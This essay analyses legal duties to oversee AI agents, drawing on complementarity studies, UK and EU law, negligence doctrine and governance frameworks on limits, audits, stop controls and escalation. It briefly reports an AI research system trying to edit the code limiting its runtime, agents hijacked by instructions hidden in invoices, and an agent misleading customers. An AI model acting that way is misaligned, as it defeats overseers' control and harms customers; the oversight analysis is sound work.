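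The left side of this inequality is the value of what the human knows and the AI doesn't. A doctor who can see that a patient looks exhausted may know something useful that isn't in the file. If the doctor has read only the same test results as the AI, they have little to add and may count the evidence twice by treating the AI's opinion as independent confirmation. In this model, if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it, AI alone eventually does better than the two together. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) applies a similar model to two older systems. GPT-4o did better alone than with a human, while the weaker Llama-3.1-8b was close to the point at which the human stops helping.

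In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested how much people can add to an AI model's performance. They gave the same questions to online workers and to GPT-5-mini, a small 2025 model. The model got 68.9% right, and the workers' majority answers got 49.9% right. The model was wrong and the majority right on only 8.9% of the questions. Those questions were hard to identify, because the model was about as confident when wrong as when right. Passing its least confident answers to humans raised accuracy only to 69.3%.

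*From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial of experts rather than online workers, in which 70 clinicians diagnosed test cases. They averaged 75% with traditional resources. With an AI system, they averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when the clinicians gave theirs first. The AI alone scored 90%. Its lead over the assisted clinicians was not statistically significant, so the trial doesn't show that they made its diagnoses worse, but it gives no sign that they improved them either. A review of clinical studies, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), likewise found that clinicians with AI did not always outperform AI alone.

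Other recent studies, however, found that people can improve the results of an AI that outperforms them. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) covers the review of cases that a court may decide because the defendant never responded. The AI beat unassisted reviewers on every requirement they had to check, yet reviewers who used it generally did better than either alone and caught most of its mistakes. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people and AI systems answered 81.7% of quiz questions correctly, compared with about three quarters for the best AI on each team. The people knew only slightly more than a third of the answers on their own. Just 7.7% of the teams' final answers differed from both AI suggestions, so the people contributed mainly by choosing well between the two.

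The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* also provides a counterexample from medicine. In a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, mixed groups of doctors and AI systems were more accurate than either kind alone. Doctors and AI systems tend to make different errors, which a group can cancel out. This is a good reason to combine independent opinions, but a weaker reason to ask one doctor to approve a diagnosis the AI has already made.

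*AutoResearchClaw* (2026) reports the experiment closest to overseeing an agent. Its system takes a research project from idea to finished paper. With no human input, two of its eight valid papers reached the acceptance mark. With guidance at six important decision points, seven of eight did. With human input at every stage, only five of ten did, apparently because routine approvals added noise and no information. In one unguided run, the system wrote a complete paper comparing eight methods that had all given identical results. An automatic check let it through because the numbers were real measurements. The guided version avoided this because the system was told to check whether the methods produced different results. The experiment covered only ten topics. Each form of oversight also supplied the same input at the stages it covered, so the experiment tested when to intervene more than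 how well a real overseer would judge.

This evidence supports reducing checks much more strongly than eliminating them. People seem most useful when they know something the AI doesn't or intervene at well-chosen points, and least useful when they review everything with the same information the AI had. Most of the experiments measured average accuracy on questions with known answers, which reveals little about rare, severe failures. The researchers could tell that the AI was better only because they had the right answers, so a firm that wants to drop its reviewers needs another way to find out whether its AI is better.

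### How Britain will release drivers

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* deals with this problem for self-driving vehicles by creating a role called the "user-in-charge". This is someone in an authorised vehicle with its self-driving feature on, who is in a position to take control but isn't controlling it. Under section 47, a user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives, so they are not guilty if it runs a red light. If the car creates a dangerous situation and the person then takes over, the immunity can continue so long as they drive as well as a careful and competent driver could be expected to in the circumstances.

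Section 48 sets out when the immunity doesn't apply:

- The car has issued a "transition demand", which tells the person to take over, and the time allowed for doing so has run out. (The immunity survives if the offence results from the car breaching certain requirements of its authorisation.)
- The person has chosen to leave the car where it is illegally parked or stopped.
- The offence is driving on a toll road without paying.
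- The person has deliberately tampered with the car to use self-driving outside the authorised places and conditions, or knows that someone else has.

For other purposes the user-in-charge still counts as the driver, so being drunk or unlicensed remains an offence. Anyone who claims the immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge and had not missed a transition demand. This resembles the German rule that parents must show they supervised properly. The car's records will presumably settle most cases. A short list of things to do and not do replaces the driver's duty to watch the road.

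Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the car drives and must ensure that it continues to meet the legal test for self-driving. The government can fine the company or withdraw the authorisation, and hiding or falsifying safety information can be a crime. But the company doesn't become guilty of the traffic offences a human driver would have committed. If the car runs a red light, the safety regulator handles it instead of a traffic court.

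Drivers can't benefit from any of this until the government starts authorising vehicles. The Act received royal assent on 20 May 2024, but the law firm CMS expects full implementation only in the second half of 2027. The government was consulting until 9 September 2026 on ten draft safety principles, including one that vehicles should drive themselves only within the limits they were designed for. The Act requires the final principles to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Woods would set a lower standard by comparing the car with actual drivers, including tired and drunk ones.

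### Certifying an agent one task at a time

However well a car drives, the British law releases its driver only after the government has authorised the vehicle for particular places and conditions, and a named company must answer for it. General-purpose agents have no equivalent. No regulator has decided what safe performance would mean for a Dot, and no highway code covers everything it can do. In Kolt's example, the user who wanted $1 million hadn't even said which platforms the agent could use.

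Supporters of smaller duties can reply that regulators could certify narrow tasks one by one, much as hospitals trust trainees with one activity at a time. A certificate might cover payments of up to $5,000 to existing suppliers whose bank details haven't changed for 90 days. The company named on the certificate, rather than the clerk, would be responsible for a wrong payment within those terms. The agent would have to hand any other payment over to the clerk. A firm that removed the $5,000 limit would lose its protection.

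This could work for paying invoices. To be 95% confident that an agent gets fewer than one payment in 5,000 wrong, a tester needs to see about 15,000 error-free payments in a row. The wholesale firm would take 15 months to make that many, while the 2,000 firms that use the same agent would together take about five and a half hours. An individual overseer is therefore poorly placed to decide that an agent no longer needs checking, but a developer or regulator with data from all the firms could do so quickly. Someone would still have to check that all 15,000 payments were right, but this wouldn't have to be done at every firm.

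Such a test covers only the kinds of invoice in the sample, and fraudsters who learned the certificate's terms could design invoices to fit them. A new version of the model might also need a new test, so updating the software is a reason for more checking, whereas Fagan suggests it is nearly all the supervision that directors need to provide. The British law allows for such changes by letting the government vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. A user who couldn't reasonably have known about the change keeps the immunity.

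Much of what people want from a general-purpose agent is harder to certify because it has no clear boundaries. Certificates would suit repetitive jobs with checkable answers, such as paying invoices, but not requests like "make me $1 million". An overseer who wanted a smaller duty for open-ended work would have to rely on the agent's general record, which METR's results show can reveal little about the next task. A subscriber who asks a Dot to plan and book a family holiday would still be responsible for overseeing it, just as someone whose car drives itself rather well but has no authorisation is still legally the driver.

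## The case for larger duties as agents improve

Firms seldom keep a better agent on the same job. They raise its spending limit, connect it to more accounts and check its work less often, and each of these changes increases the harm that one mistake can do. The case for smaller duties does not account for this added harm because it compares agents doing the same job.

Suppose the wholesale firm's first invoice agent got one payment in 50 wrong, so the firm let it pay only small bills, averaging $1,000. If money sent to the wrong account never comes back, the expected loss was $20 a payment. The upgraded agent gets one in 5,000 wrong, so the firm lets it pay bills averaging $200,000. The expected loss is now $40 a payment. The agent is 100 times as reliable, yet under the Hand formula the firm should be willing to spend more on checking each payment than before. If the firm had kept the old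 limit, the expected loss would have fallen to 20 cents, and the clerk could reasonably have checked less.

These numbers are invented, and whether real firms extend their agents' reach faster than the agents improve probably varies from job to job. But the example shows that the case for larger oversight duties depends on people responding to better agents by trusting them with more. Its supporters can accept that agents are improving.

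The longer an agent works without reporting back, the more work it can build on an early mistake. An agent that reports every ten minutes can build at most ten minutes of work on the mistake, while one that works alone overnight can build eight hours, and some of that work may have gone out to customers by morning.

### Giving up control

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that risks to people rise as users give up more control. They divide systems into five levels. At the lowest, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths a programmer has written. At the third, it chooses which tool to use and how. At the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code.

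Mitchell and colleagues object only to building "fully autonomous" agents, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. They examine how increasing autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. Greater autonomy increases both the benefits and the risks for efficiency, but they think it increases the risks for safety and security. Up to the fourth level of autonomy, developers control what code an agent can use, so they can stop it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can create security holes that nobody foresaw.

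This is a survey of products and earlier research, and it doesn't measure how much risk each level adds. It is also about autonomy, which is different from competence. A highly competent agent that can only read one folder has little autonomy. Competence matters because it leads people to hand over control, and because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, people are more likely to trust a system wrongly if it is usually right.

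One of their examples is now out of date, in a way that strengthens their case. They warned that an agent connected to a bank account could drain it, and noted that technology companies had held back from releasing agents that buy things on their own. Less than two years later, anyone could have a Dot that makes purchases for $20 a month.

They also recall a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on the way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. This is a good reason to keep humans involved where a single mistake could be catastrophic. But those people had a second source of information, and a clerk who sees only the invoice the agent has already read is in a weaker position to catch an error.

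### Microsoft's comparison with insiders

Companies put more controls around a finance director than around a trainee, even if the director is better at the job, because the director can move more money. A second person signs large transfers, and outside auditors check the accounts. Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella (2026), applies the same thinking to AI models in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*. He argues, without assuming that models are malicious, that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised.

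The risk that an attacker will compromise the agent is the stronger half of the argument for larger duties. Even a record of 15,000 correct payments is weak evidence of what an agent will do when a fraudster hides instructions in an invoice. A more capable agent with wider access is also more useful to an attacker who takes it over.

Nadella concludes that a company can't hand responsibility to its supplier, whatever assurances the supplier gives. Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, lists Nadella's seven principles. Under these, companies should not depend on a single model for an important outcome or let a model check its own work. They should keep tamper-proof records of what models do, test whole systems continually, decide for themselves what a model may access, and run audits that don't rely on the model under review. An authorised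 person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. When something fails, the company should quickly tell the people affected.

This advice is sensible, though Microsoft has a commercial interest in it because it sells software for managing identities and permissions. In *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, Neely (2026) gives the example of a brilliant analyst who doesn't get signing rights on the treasury account, because how capable someone is and how much authority to give them are separate questions. Neely thinks most companies that deploy AI answer both with one click.

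A month before Nadella's essay, Microsoft published a draft "Humanist AI Code of Conduct" for its own models. The 37-page document is meant to guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

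These rules apply to models and don't tell a customer's overseer what to do, but they matter to overseers because a duty to stop an agent is useless if the agent resists. They could also support the opposite position, because a model that reliably followed them would arguably need less monitoring, just as an obedient child needs less supervision under German law. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so nobody knows how reliably its models would follow it.

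### When nobody saw the accident coming

An obvious defence for firms whose agents cause harm is that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do. People aren't liable in negligence for dangers no reasonable person would have foreseen, and agents are often unpredictable. If this defence usually worked, firms with the least predictable agents would be the best protected.

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) considers how American courts should respond when agents injure people. In one example, an agent that controls a home's appliances turns on the electric stove while the resident is asleep. Something nearby catches fire, and the resident is burned and inhales smoke. The developer might say it could not have foreseen this sequence of events.

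Foreseeability can come up at three stages of a negligence case:

- **Duty.** Some states more or less presume that the defendant owed the victim a duty. Others, including New York, look closely at the facts, so a judge may dismiss the claim before a jury hears it.
- **Breach.** A jury considers the risks a sensible person would have seen. The exact injury need not have been foreseeable.
- **Proximate cause.** The jury also decides whether the injury was close enough to those risks. A claim can fail here if the harm was of an unexpected kind or came about through an unexpected chain of events.

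Abungu borrows an example about breach from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi. Two friends get equally drunk and drive home, and one hits a mailbox while the other kills two teenagers. They were equally negligent because each exposed other people to the same range of dangers. In the same way, a firm that gives an untested agent control of a stove can be careless about fire without having imagined how the fire would start. An unforeseen route to the harm need not excuse the firm, though it sometimes will at the last stage of the negligence analysis.

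The breach stage also provides the strongest legal support for larger duties. American courts generally require more care as foreseeable harm becomes more likely or more severe. Judges could therefore expect more care from a firm that lets its agent make larger payments, without needing a special rule for AI.

Abungu wants to make the duty stage easier for victims by having judges treat any personal injury as foreseeable if it resulted from an agent's misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended). Abungu argues that developers chose to make agents opaque and independent for better performance, so they should not benefit from the resulting unpredictability. Abungu suggests that they could have used more transparent methods, such as decision trees. That isn't very convincing, since nobody knows how to build a general-purpose agent from decision trees.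 But developers can still choose whether to sell an agent whose behaviour they can't predict.

The proposal covers only developers and only personal injury, so it wouldn't help a supplier whose payment went astray. Its reasoning partly extends to deployers, because the wholesale firm chose to connect an opaque agent to its bank account, even though it didn't make the agent opaque.

### Warnings from other people's accidents

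Juries are supposed to judge a defendant by what it knew or should have known at the time. What an agent's overseer should have known could change quickly, because developers and researchers publish accounts of failures. After the reports that Sakana's research system had tried to edit the code that limited its running time, a firm would find it harder to claim that it could not have foreseen such behaviour. It might have to explain why it let an agent edit its own limits.

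A more specific report should count as stronger notice. If a developer tells customers that its agent misreads one supplier's invoices, those customers are in much the same position as the bank employee whose colleague told her about her son and the alarm button. A newspaper story about a different agent is closer to the general knowledge that teenagers crash cars, which wasn't enough to make the parents liable in *Lott*.

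A general warning may be too vague to help a clerk decide which payment to stop, but it may still matter when a firm decides what an agent can access. Courts would probably expect a bank to follow such reports more closely than they would expect a family to when it uses an agent to order groceries. Published incidents therefore help with the problem of 2,000 firms that each see only their own errors. They do so by adding to the duty, since somebody at each firm now has to read the reports and act on them.

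### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14(3) of the European Union's AI Act requires oversight measures to be commensurate with a system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider (the Act's word for a developer) must build in some measures, where technically feasible, and may leave others to the deployer.

Under this provision, greater autonomy calls for more oversight, while greater accuracy could call for less by reducing the risk. The Act has no formula for weighing the two when an agent becomes both more autonomous and more accurate.

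Under Article 14(4), the provider must supply the system in such a way that the people overseeing it can, as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
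- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

Under Article 26, a deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use and tell the provider if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

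Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, points out that Article 14 is about whether somebody can actually override the system, which a regulator can't easily observe. A regulator can see that a firm appointed and trained an overseer, but not whether the overseer would notice a mistake. Bauer thinks overseers lose the ability to notice mistakes precisely when the system is good. If so, a deployer may have to work harder to keep its overseers effective as the system improves, for example by training them on mistakes they would otherwise rarely see.

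These duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit decisions and education. The European Commission has estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market fall into this class. The wholesaler's invoice agent probably wouldn't be high-risk. People using AI for personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers under the Act, so someone whose Dot does the shopping has no duties under Article 26.

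The duties also do not apply yet. Those for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring and credit, were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to Bauer, the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028.

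### Can a law make people wary?

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act's clause on automation bias is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They doubt that it will do much as written, because it requires providers only to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias. A provider might think a paragraph in the manual was enough. Laux and Ruschemeier would require measures that make the bias less likely.

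They also think the clause puts the duty on the wrong company, or at least on too few. A provider controls the screen the overseer looks at and the instructions that come with it. But people also rely too heavily on machines when they are tired, overworked or badly trained, and the deployer controls most of those conditions. Article 26(2) requires deployers to appoint competent, trained and supported overseers. It doesn't mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the duty should include making overseers aware of it.

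Proving a violation would be difficult because awareness is a state of mind, and one bad approval rarely shows that the overseer trusted the machine too much. A court would probably have to rely on an expert who examined the working conditions and records. Time stamps might show, for instance, that an overseer had approved 300 decisions in ten minutes.

Sometimes people won't agree that there was a mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier cite an example from other researchers in which the provider of a hiring system promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system selects three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test. With numbers this small, an overseer might reasonably think the process was fair, and European discrimination law doesn't depend on the provider's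 threshold.

A stricter duty could also make overseers too suspicious. Providers worried about the clause might design systems that encourage people to overrule the output, and the deployer and the people affected would suffer from the extra errors, as the wholesale firm did when its clerk changed correct payments. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that legislators may have accepted some human error in order to keep decisions in human hands. If so, anyone who defends larger duties as a way to prevent harm needs evidence that the checks prevent it.

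### Lawyers and false citations

Lawyers already have a duty to check what AI gives them, and courts have repeatedly enforced it. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal claims are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it. The rule predates generative AI and applies however good the software is.

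In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The judge saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool. Legal research tools have since improved, and many now search databases of real cases, but courts still expect lawyers to check every citation. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 over a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from cases were fabricated. The court held that lawyers must personally read and verify every authority they cite, wherever they found it. It also declined to award legal fees to the other side, whose lawyers hadn't noticed the fabrications either.

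The duty also covers people who did not use the AI. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case over false citations, although only one of them had used ChatGPT.

Two federal appeals courts continued in this direction in 2026. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and held that ignorance of the risks of unchecked AI output was no longer an excuse, if it ever had been, because publicity about earlier cases had put the profession on notice. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, the Sixth Circuit fined two lawyers $15,000 each for briefs with false citations.

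The legal profession has been more flexible about other work. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association's ethics committee advised that how much a lawyer should check an AI tool's output depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts may not need to read them all if they have tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate.

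Lawyers' duty to check their citations is a good example of a duty that has lasted as tools improved, but it hasn't grown. Citations are also unusually easy to check, since a lawyer can find out in minutes whether a case exists. Courts can fairly punish lawyers who skip this check because any of them could have done it.

### A duty nobody can perform

Overseers often can't review everything an agent does. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine a research leader whose agent handles her correspondence continuously, at dozens of messages an hour. At 40 an hour, the agent would handle 960 messages a day. If she spent one minute reviewing each, she would need 16 hours a day.

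The main objection to larger duties is that if the law requires people to do something impossible, they will fail, and the requirement will only determine whom to blame. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", a human who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A firm might even prefer this arrangement, because it could shift legal blame to an overseer who had clicked "approve" 900 times.

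Supporters of larger duties can reply that nobody had to deploy the agent. If a firm can't supervise an agent that makes $200,000 payments, it shouldn't let the agent make them. This is the reasoning behind negligent entrustment. In moral philosophy, Baum and colleagues make a related argument that whoever sets an agent to work must answer for what it does, even if they aren't at fault, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. This obligation is moral and doesn't settle who should pay.

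The reply is persuasive about dangerous access, but if supervising means following every step, it would also rule out work that people can check by other means. Nobody could follow the 1,000 agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem, and nobody needed to, because a computer could check the finished proof. Keeping agents out of use can also do harm. If a hospital rejects an agent because no doctor can follow all its work, patients may get slower or less accurate care.

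The reply also applies only to whoever made the decision. The research leader chose her agent and can switch it off, but the accounts clerk may not have made any such choice. Article 26 reflects this difference by making the deployer responsible for giving its overseers enough authority and support, and a larger duty for the firm need not mean a larger one for the clerk. If the clerk warns that one person can't keep track of 40 agents, and the firm adds ten more, the clerk has done about as much as the job allows.

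## The case for replacing constant watching with limits and audits

The research leader can't read 960 messages a day, but she can decide what her agent may send and look through a sample of its messages at the end of the week. Supporters of a changed duty think she should be responsible for doing those things. If the agent sends one bad email, they would ask whether she chose, instructed, limited and checked it sensibly, not why she failed to catch that email. German judges reasoned similarly about the father whose son shared music online.

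A person who watches every action can also miss the harm. In an example from Baum and colleagues, the research leader's agent declines meetings for her, always for a good reason, such as a full diary or a minor topic. Over a week, most of the refusals fall on her students, who tend to ask at short notice. She would object to that pattern if she saw it, but she could have approved each refusal without noticing it. An audit of the whole week would be more likely to reveal it.

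### Why monitoring isn't enough

Agents are hard to monitor partly because they work fast, but Kolt points out that some of their work is hard to judge at any speed. Clients of investment advisers have long had this problem, because often nobody can tell at the time whether the advice is sound. The same is true when an agent makes business decisions for an online shop. Other agents could do the monitoring, but they can fail in the same ways, and people may trust this arrangement too much. Even good monitoring only finds problems, so someone still has to prevent them.

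Employers usually supplement monitoring with incentives, such as a bonus or the threat of dismissal. Kolt doubts that these will work on agents, which don't pursue money unless somebody programs them to. Agents also often fail because they can't do the task, which a bonus wouldn't fix. A firm that can't watch an agent constantly or motivate it has to rely heavily on limiting what it can do.

Kolt's point about prevention also applies to audits. By the time an audit finds a wrong payment, the money has gone. Prevention therefore has to come mostly from limits, and audits are useful mainly for showing where the limits are wrong.

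### What is the human there to do?

Lawmakers often respond to worries about an algorithm by requiring a human somewhere in the process. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after the old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A rule that merely adds a person doesn't address the problems that come from combining people and machines, though such lists encourage the hope that the combination will have the strengths of both.

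Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles that a human overseer might have. A clerk who approves payments, for example, could be there to correct errors, take over when the software breaks down, slow the process down, give suppliers reasons for a decision, or take responsibility if money goes missing. The clerk needs time and good information to correct errors, but not to take the blame. If the firm never specifies the clerk's role, it can tell regulators that the clerk is a safeguard and also blame the clerk when a supplier isn't paid.

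Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state what purpose the human serves and then regulate the person, the machine and the organisation together. They think regulators have done this successfully for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. They take no side on whether people or algorithms should make a particular decision.

The researcher Ben Green counted more than forty government policies that require human involvement in algorithmic decisions, a figure Crootof and colleagues cite. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argued that people mostly can't do what these policies ask, and that the policies make faulty algorithms seem safer than they are. He proposed institutional oversight instead. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would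 then review the agency's case before it could go ahead.

Green's demand for evidence makes sense for private firms too, even though a wholesaler doesn't owe the public that kind of explanation. If a firm relies on a clerk's approval to stop bad payments, it should have some reason to believe that the clerk stops them.

### A standard for negligence cases

Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, tries to make these ideas usable in court, starting with a problem in applying the Hand formula. Suppose a hospital buys an AI system because it detects tumours that doctors can't see. If the doctor is supposed to confirm each finding by eye, no amount of effort will be enough. The burden of the precaution is effectively infinite, so the formula can't be used to determine how careful the doctor should have been. Courts may then fall back on hindsight and treat the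 accident itself as proof of carelessness.

Htin would replace this impossible task with three duties whose cost a court could estimate:

- **The deployer** must design the overseer's job around what people can do and train overseers on the system's failures. Sometimes it should slow them down, for example by having judges enter their reasoning before they see a risk score.
- **The developer** must show that people can oversee its system. If the system causes harm that nobody can explain, the court would presume that the developer was negligent unless it proved that it had followed a recognised risk-management standard.
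- **Both** must keep monitoring the system after release. Developers would fix known faults, and deployers would report major failures and near misses to a central database. Not having looked at the database would be no excuse.

The presumption would shift the burden of proof to the developer, much as German law shifts it to parents. The database would let the 2,000 firms using the same invoice agent learn from each other's errors.

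### Seven steps a court could examine

Together, these proposals suggest a duty with seven steps. The wholesale firm would carry them out in roughly the following order, and a court could examine each one separately.

The firm first tests the agent on the job it will do. A test on invoices uses the firm's own formats and includes some duplicate bills and a few forgeries. The firm should run each test several times, because an agent can get the same invoice right once and wrong the next time. It would be careless to rely on the developer's general score, because METR found that agents perform unevenly on tasks of similar length. It would also be careless to rely on last year's results if the developer has since replaced the model.

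Next, the firm gives the agent as little access as the job allows. An invoice agent needs to read invoices and make payments, but not to change suppliers' bank details. A login that can't change them is a stronger safeguard than an instruction not to. A firm that gave the agent the finance director's login to get started quickly would have trouble defending itself.

Many mistakes matter much less if someone can undo them. The firm might hold each payment for 24 hours before releasing it, or keep a copy of every file the agent changes. Such precautions are often cheap, so leaving them out is hard to justify under the Hand formula.

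A person should approve any action that can't be undone. If a clerk reviews only payments above $5,000 and payments to new bank accounts, they may have 20 to check each month instead of 1,000, which leaves time to phone the supplier. A firm is careless if it requires no approvals, which leaves its worst mistakes without a check, or if it requires so many that nobody reads them.

The firm also has to keep logs that the agent can't alter. They should record what the agent saw and did as well as the result, because an auditor couldn't tell from a list of payments that the agent had stopped comparing invoices with orders. If the firm audits once a month, it has to keep the logs for longer than a week.

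A firm can easily run a poor audit that looks diligent. If the agent gets one payment in 5,000 wrong and a clerk checks 50 random payments a month, the clerk will find an error about once every eight years on average, so the firm should take little comfort from a clean record. It should also check the riskiest payments and look for patterns, such as a supplier that the agent pays unusually often.

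Lastly, the firm tightens its controls after a warning sign. It might lower the payment limit, require more approvals, or switch the agent off until it understands the fault. Courts are likely to be least forgiving of a firm that skips this step, judging by the case of the mother whose son pressed the bank's alarm a second time. A firm that found two misdirected payments in March and changed nothing in April would be in much the same position as she was.

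Most of these decisions belong to the firm rather than the clerk. They also take time, which Baum and colleagues think employers must provide. Someone who lets a Dot buy the groceries could do much less, perhaps setting a spending cap and reading the monthly statement.

Baum and colleagues would hold the firm at fault if it sets careless limits or skips its audits. If it sets sensible limits and the software exceeds them, they think the provider should be held responsible. And if a firm can't set workable limits or understand the logs, they think it shouldn't deploy the agent yet. This is close to the rule on negligent entrustment.

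### How many agents can one person answer for?

In management, "span of control" means the number of people who report to one manager. For AI agents, it means the number of agents one person can answer for. The German landlord gave one manager three blocks to look after, which was too many, at least when the person sanding the path was 76.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to widen that span. In its "Autonomy Under Law" design, the responsible person decides as much as possible in advance by writing or approving rules. Separate software checks each action against the rules before it happens, and allows it, refuses it, forwards it, or escalates it to that person. Only escalations take up the person's time. The paper compares this to an investor setting the prices at which to buy and sell shares. The trades may happen while the investor is asleep,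 but they can still fairly be attributed to the investor.

If limits and audits can replace constant watching, the number of agents is a poor measure of an overseer's workload. A clerk who has five hours a day for escalations and needs ten minutes for each can handle 30 a day. That is enough to oversee 30 agents that each escalate once a day, but only five that each escalate six times.

Averages can be misleading because copies of the same agent tend to get stuck on the same things. If a large supplier changes its invoice format and all 30 agents escalate four times in one morning, the clerk has 120 requests, or 20 hours of work. A firm should therefore base the number of agents on the clerk's workload on a bad day.

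To handle such floods, Blycha and colleagues' design limits the rate of escalations. Agents that exceed the limit lose some of their powers or need a second person's approval. The system also records who gave each approval, so a firm can trace careless ones. Blycha and colleagues expect to add software that learns from the responsible person's past decisions. It could tighten the agent's limits, but only that person could approve loosening them.

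Nobody knows yet how well all this would work, and the simulation meant to measure it is still to come. Rules written in advance also miss whatever their author didn't think of. In an example that Blycha and colleagues adapt from Kolt, an agent running an online business could stay within its spending limit and deal only with approved partners while misleading customers about prices. As a second check, they suggest having software compare the agent's messages with a plain-language rule against misleading customers. But they acknowledge that their design can't ensure people think carefully about the escalations they receive.

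### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has turned a similar approach into official guidance. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026; current version published in May) accepts that continuous human oversight of everything agents do is impractical at scale. But it also says that organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do.

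IMDA's recommendations cover all seven steps in some form. It advises organisations to give agents the minimum access they need, test whole workflows, and require approval for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or out of character. It generally prefers technical limits to written instructions. It also sensibly recommends that users should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves, and that an action that needs approval should not go ahead when nobody is available to approve it.

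In one of the framework's case studies, Dayos, a business software company, sorted tasks by risk. Dayos uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests, and it scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review it.

| Share of requests | Example | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets | Act once the user confirms, with later audits of a sample |
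| 30% | Diagnosing failed connections between systems | Propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes | Nothing |

Dayos saved $121,000 a year in licence fees by replacing its old system, but the case study doesn't give the agent's error rate. The company also regards every action in the first group as fully reversible, which seems optimistic. If an impostor talks the agent into resetting someone's password, Dayos can reset it again, but the impostor will still know whatever they read in the meantime. Asking the user to confirm wouldn't help, because the impostor would be the one confirming.

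IMDA also wants organisations to check their overseers, and suggests tracking how often they reject or change what an agent proposes, because a low rate may mean they are approving everything without reading it. This rate becomes harder to interpret as agents improve. If an agent gets one payment in 5,000 wrong, a perfect clerk approves 99.98% of its payments, and a clerk who never looks approves 100%. IMDA also recommends recording how quickly overseers respond, which is more informative because nobody can check an invoice properly in two seconds.

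The EU's AI Act focuses on whether an overseer can understand and stop a system. Singapore's framework says more about which actions should reach an overseer, but it is guidance, not law. Its most likely legal effect is as evidence of what a reasonable firm would have done.

### When the paperwork is in order

A duty that consists of steps gives firms an incentive to complete the steps without regard to their purpose. A firm can write a policy, hold a monthly review and file the minutes without changing anything about its agent. Baum and colleagues call this "oversight theatre" and admit that their own approach doesn't prevent it. The problem may be bigger for Htin's standard, under which a developer could defend itself with documents showing that it followed a recognised framework. Such documents are good evidence that the developer took the steps, but weaker evidence that the steps helped.

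A court could treat compliance with an AI standard as evidence of care, but not as proof. Judge Learned Hand took a similar view of industry custom in 1932, in a case about barges lost in a storm. The tugs pulling them had no working radios, so their crews had missed the weather forecasts. Radios were not yet standard on tugs, but Hand held their owner liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

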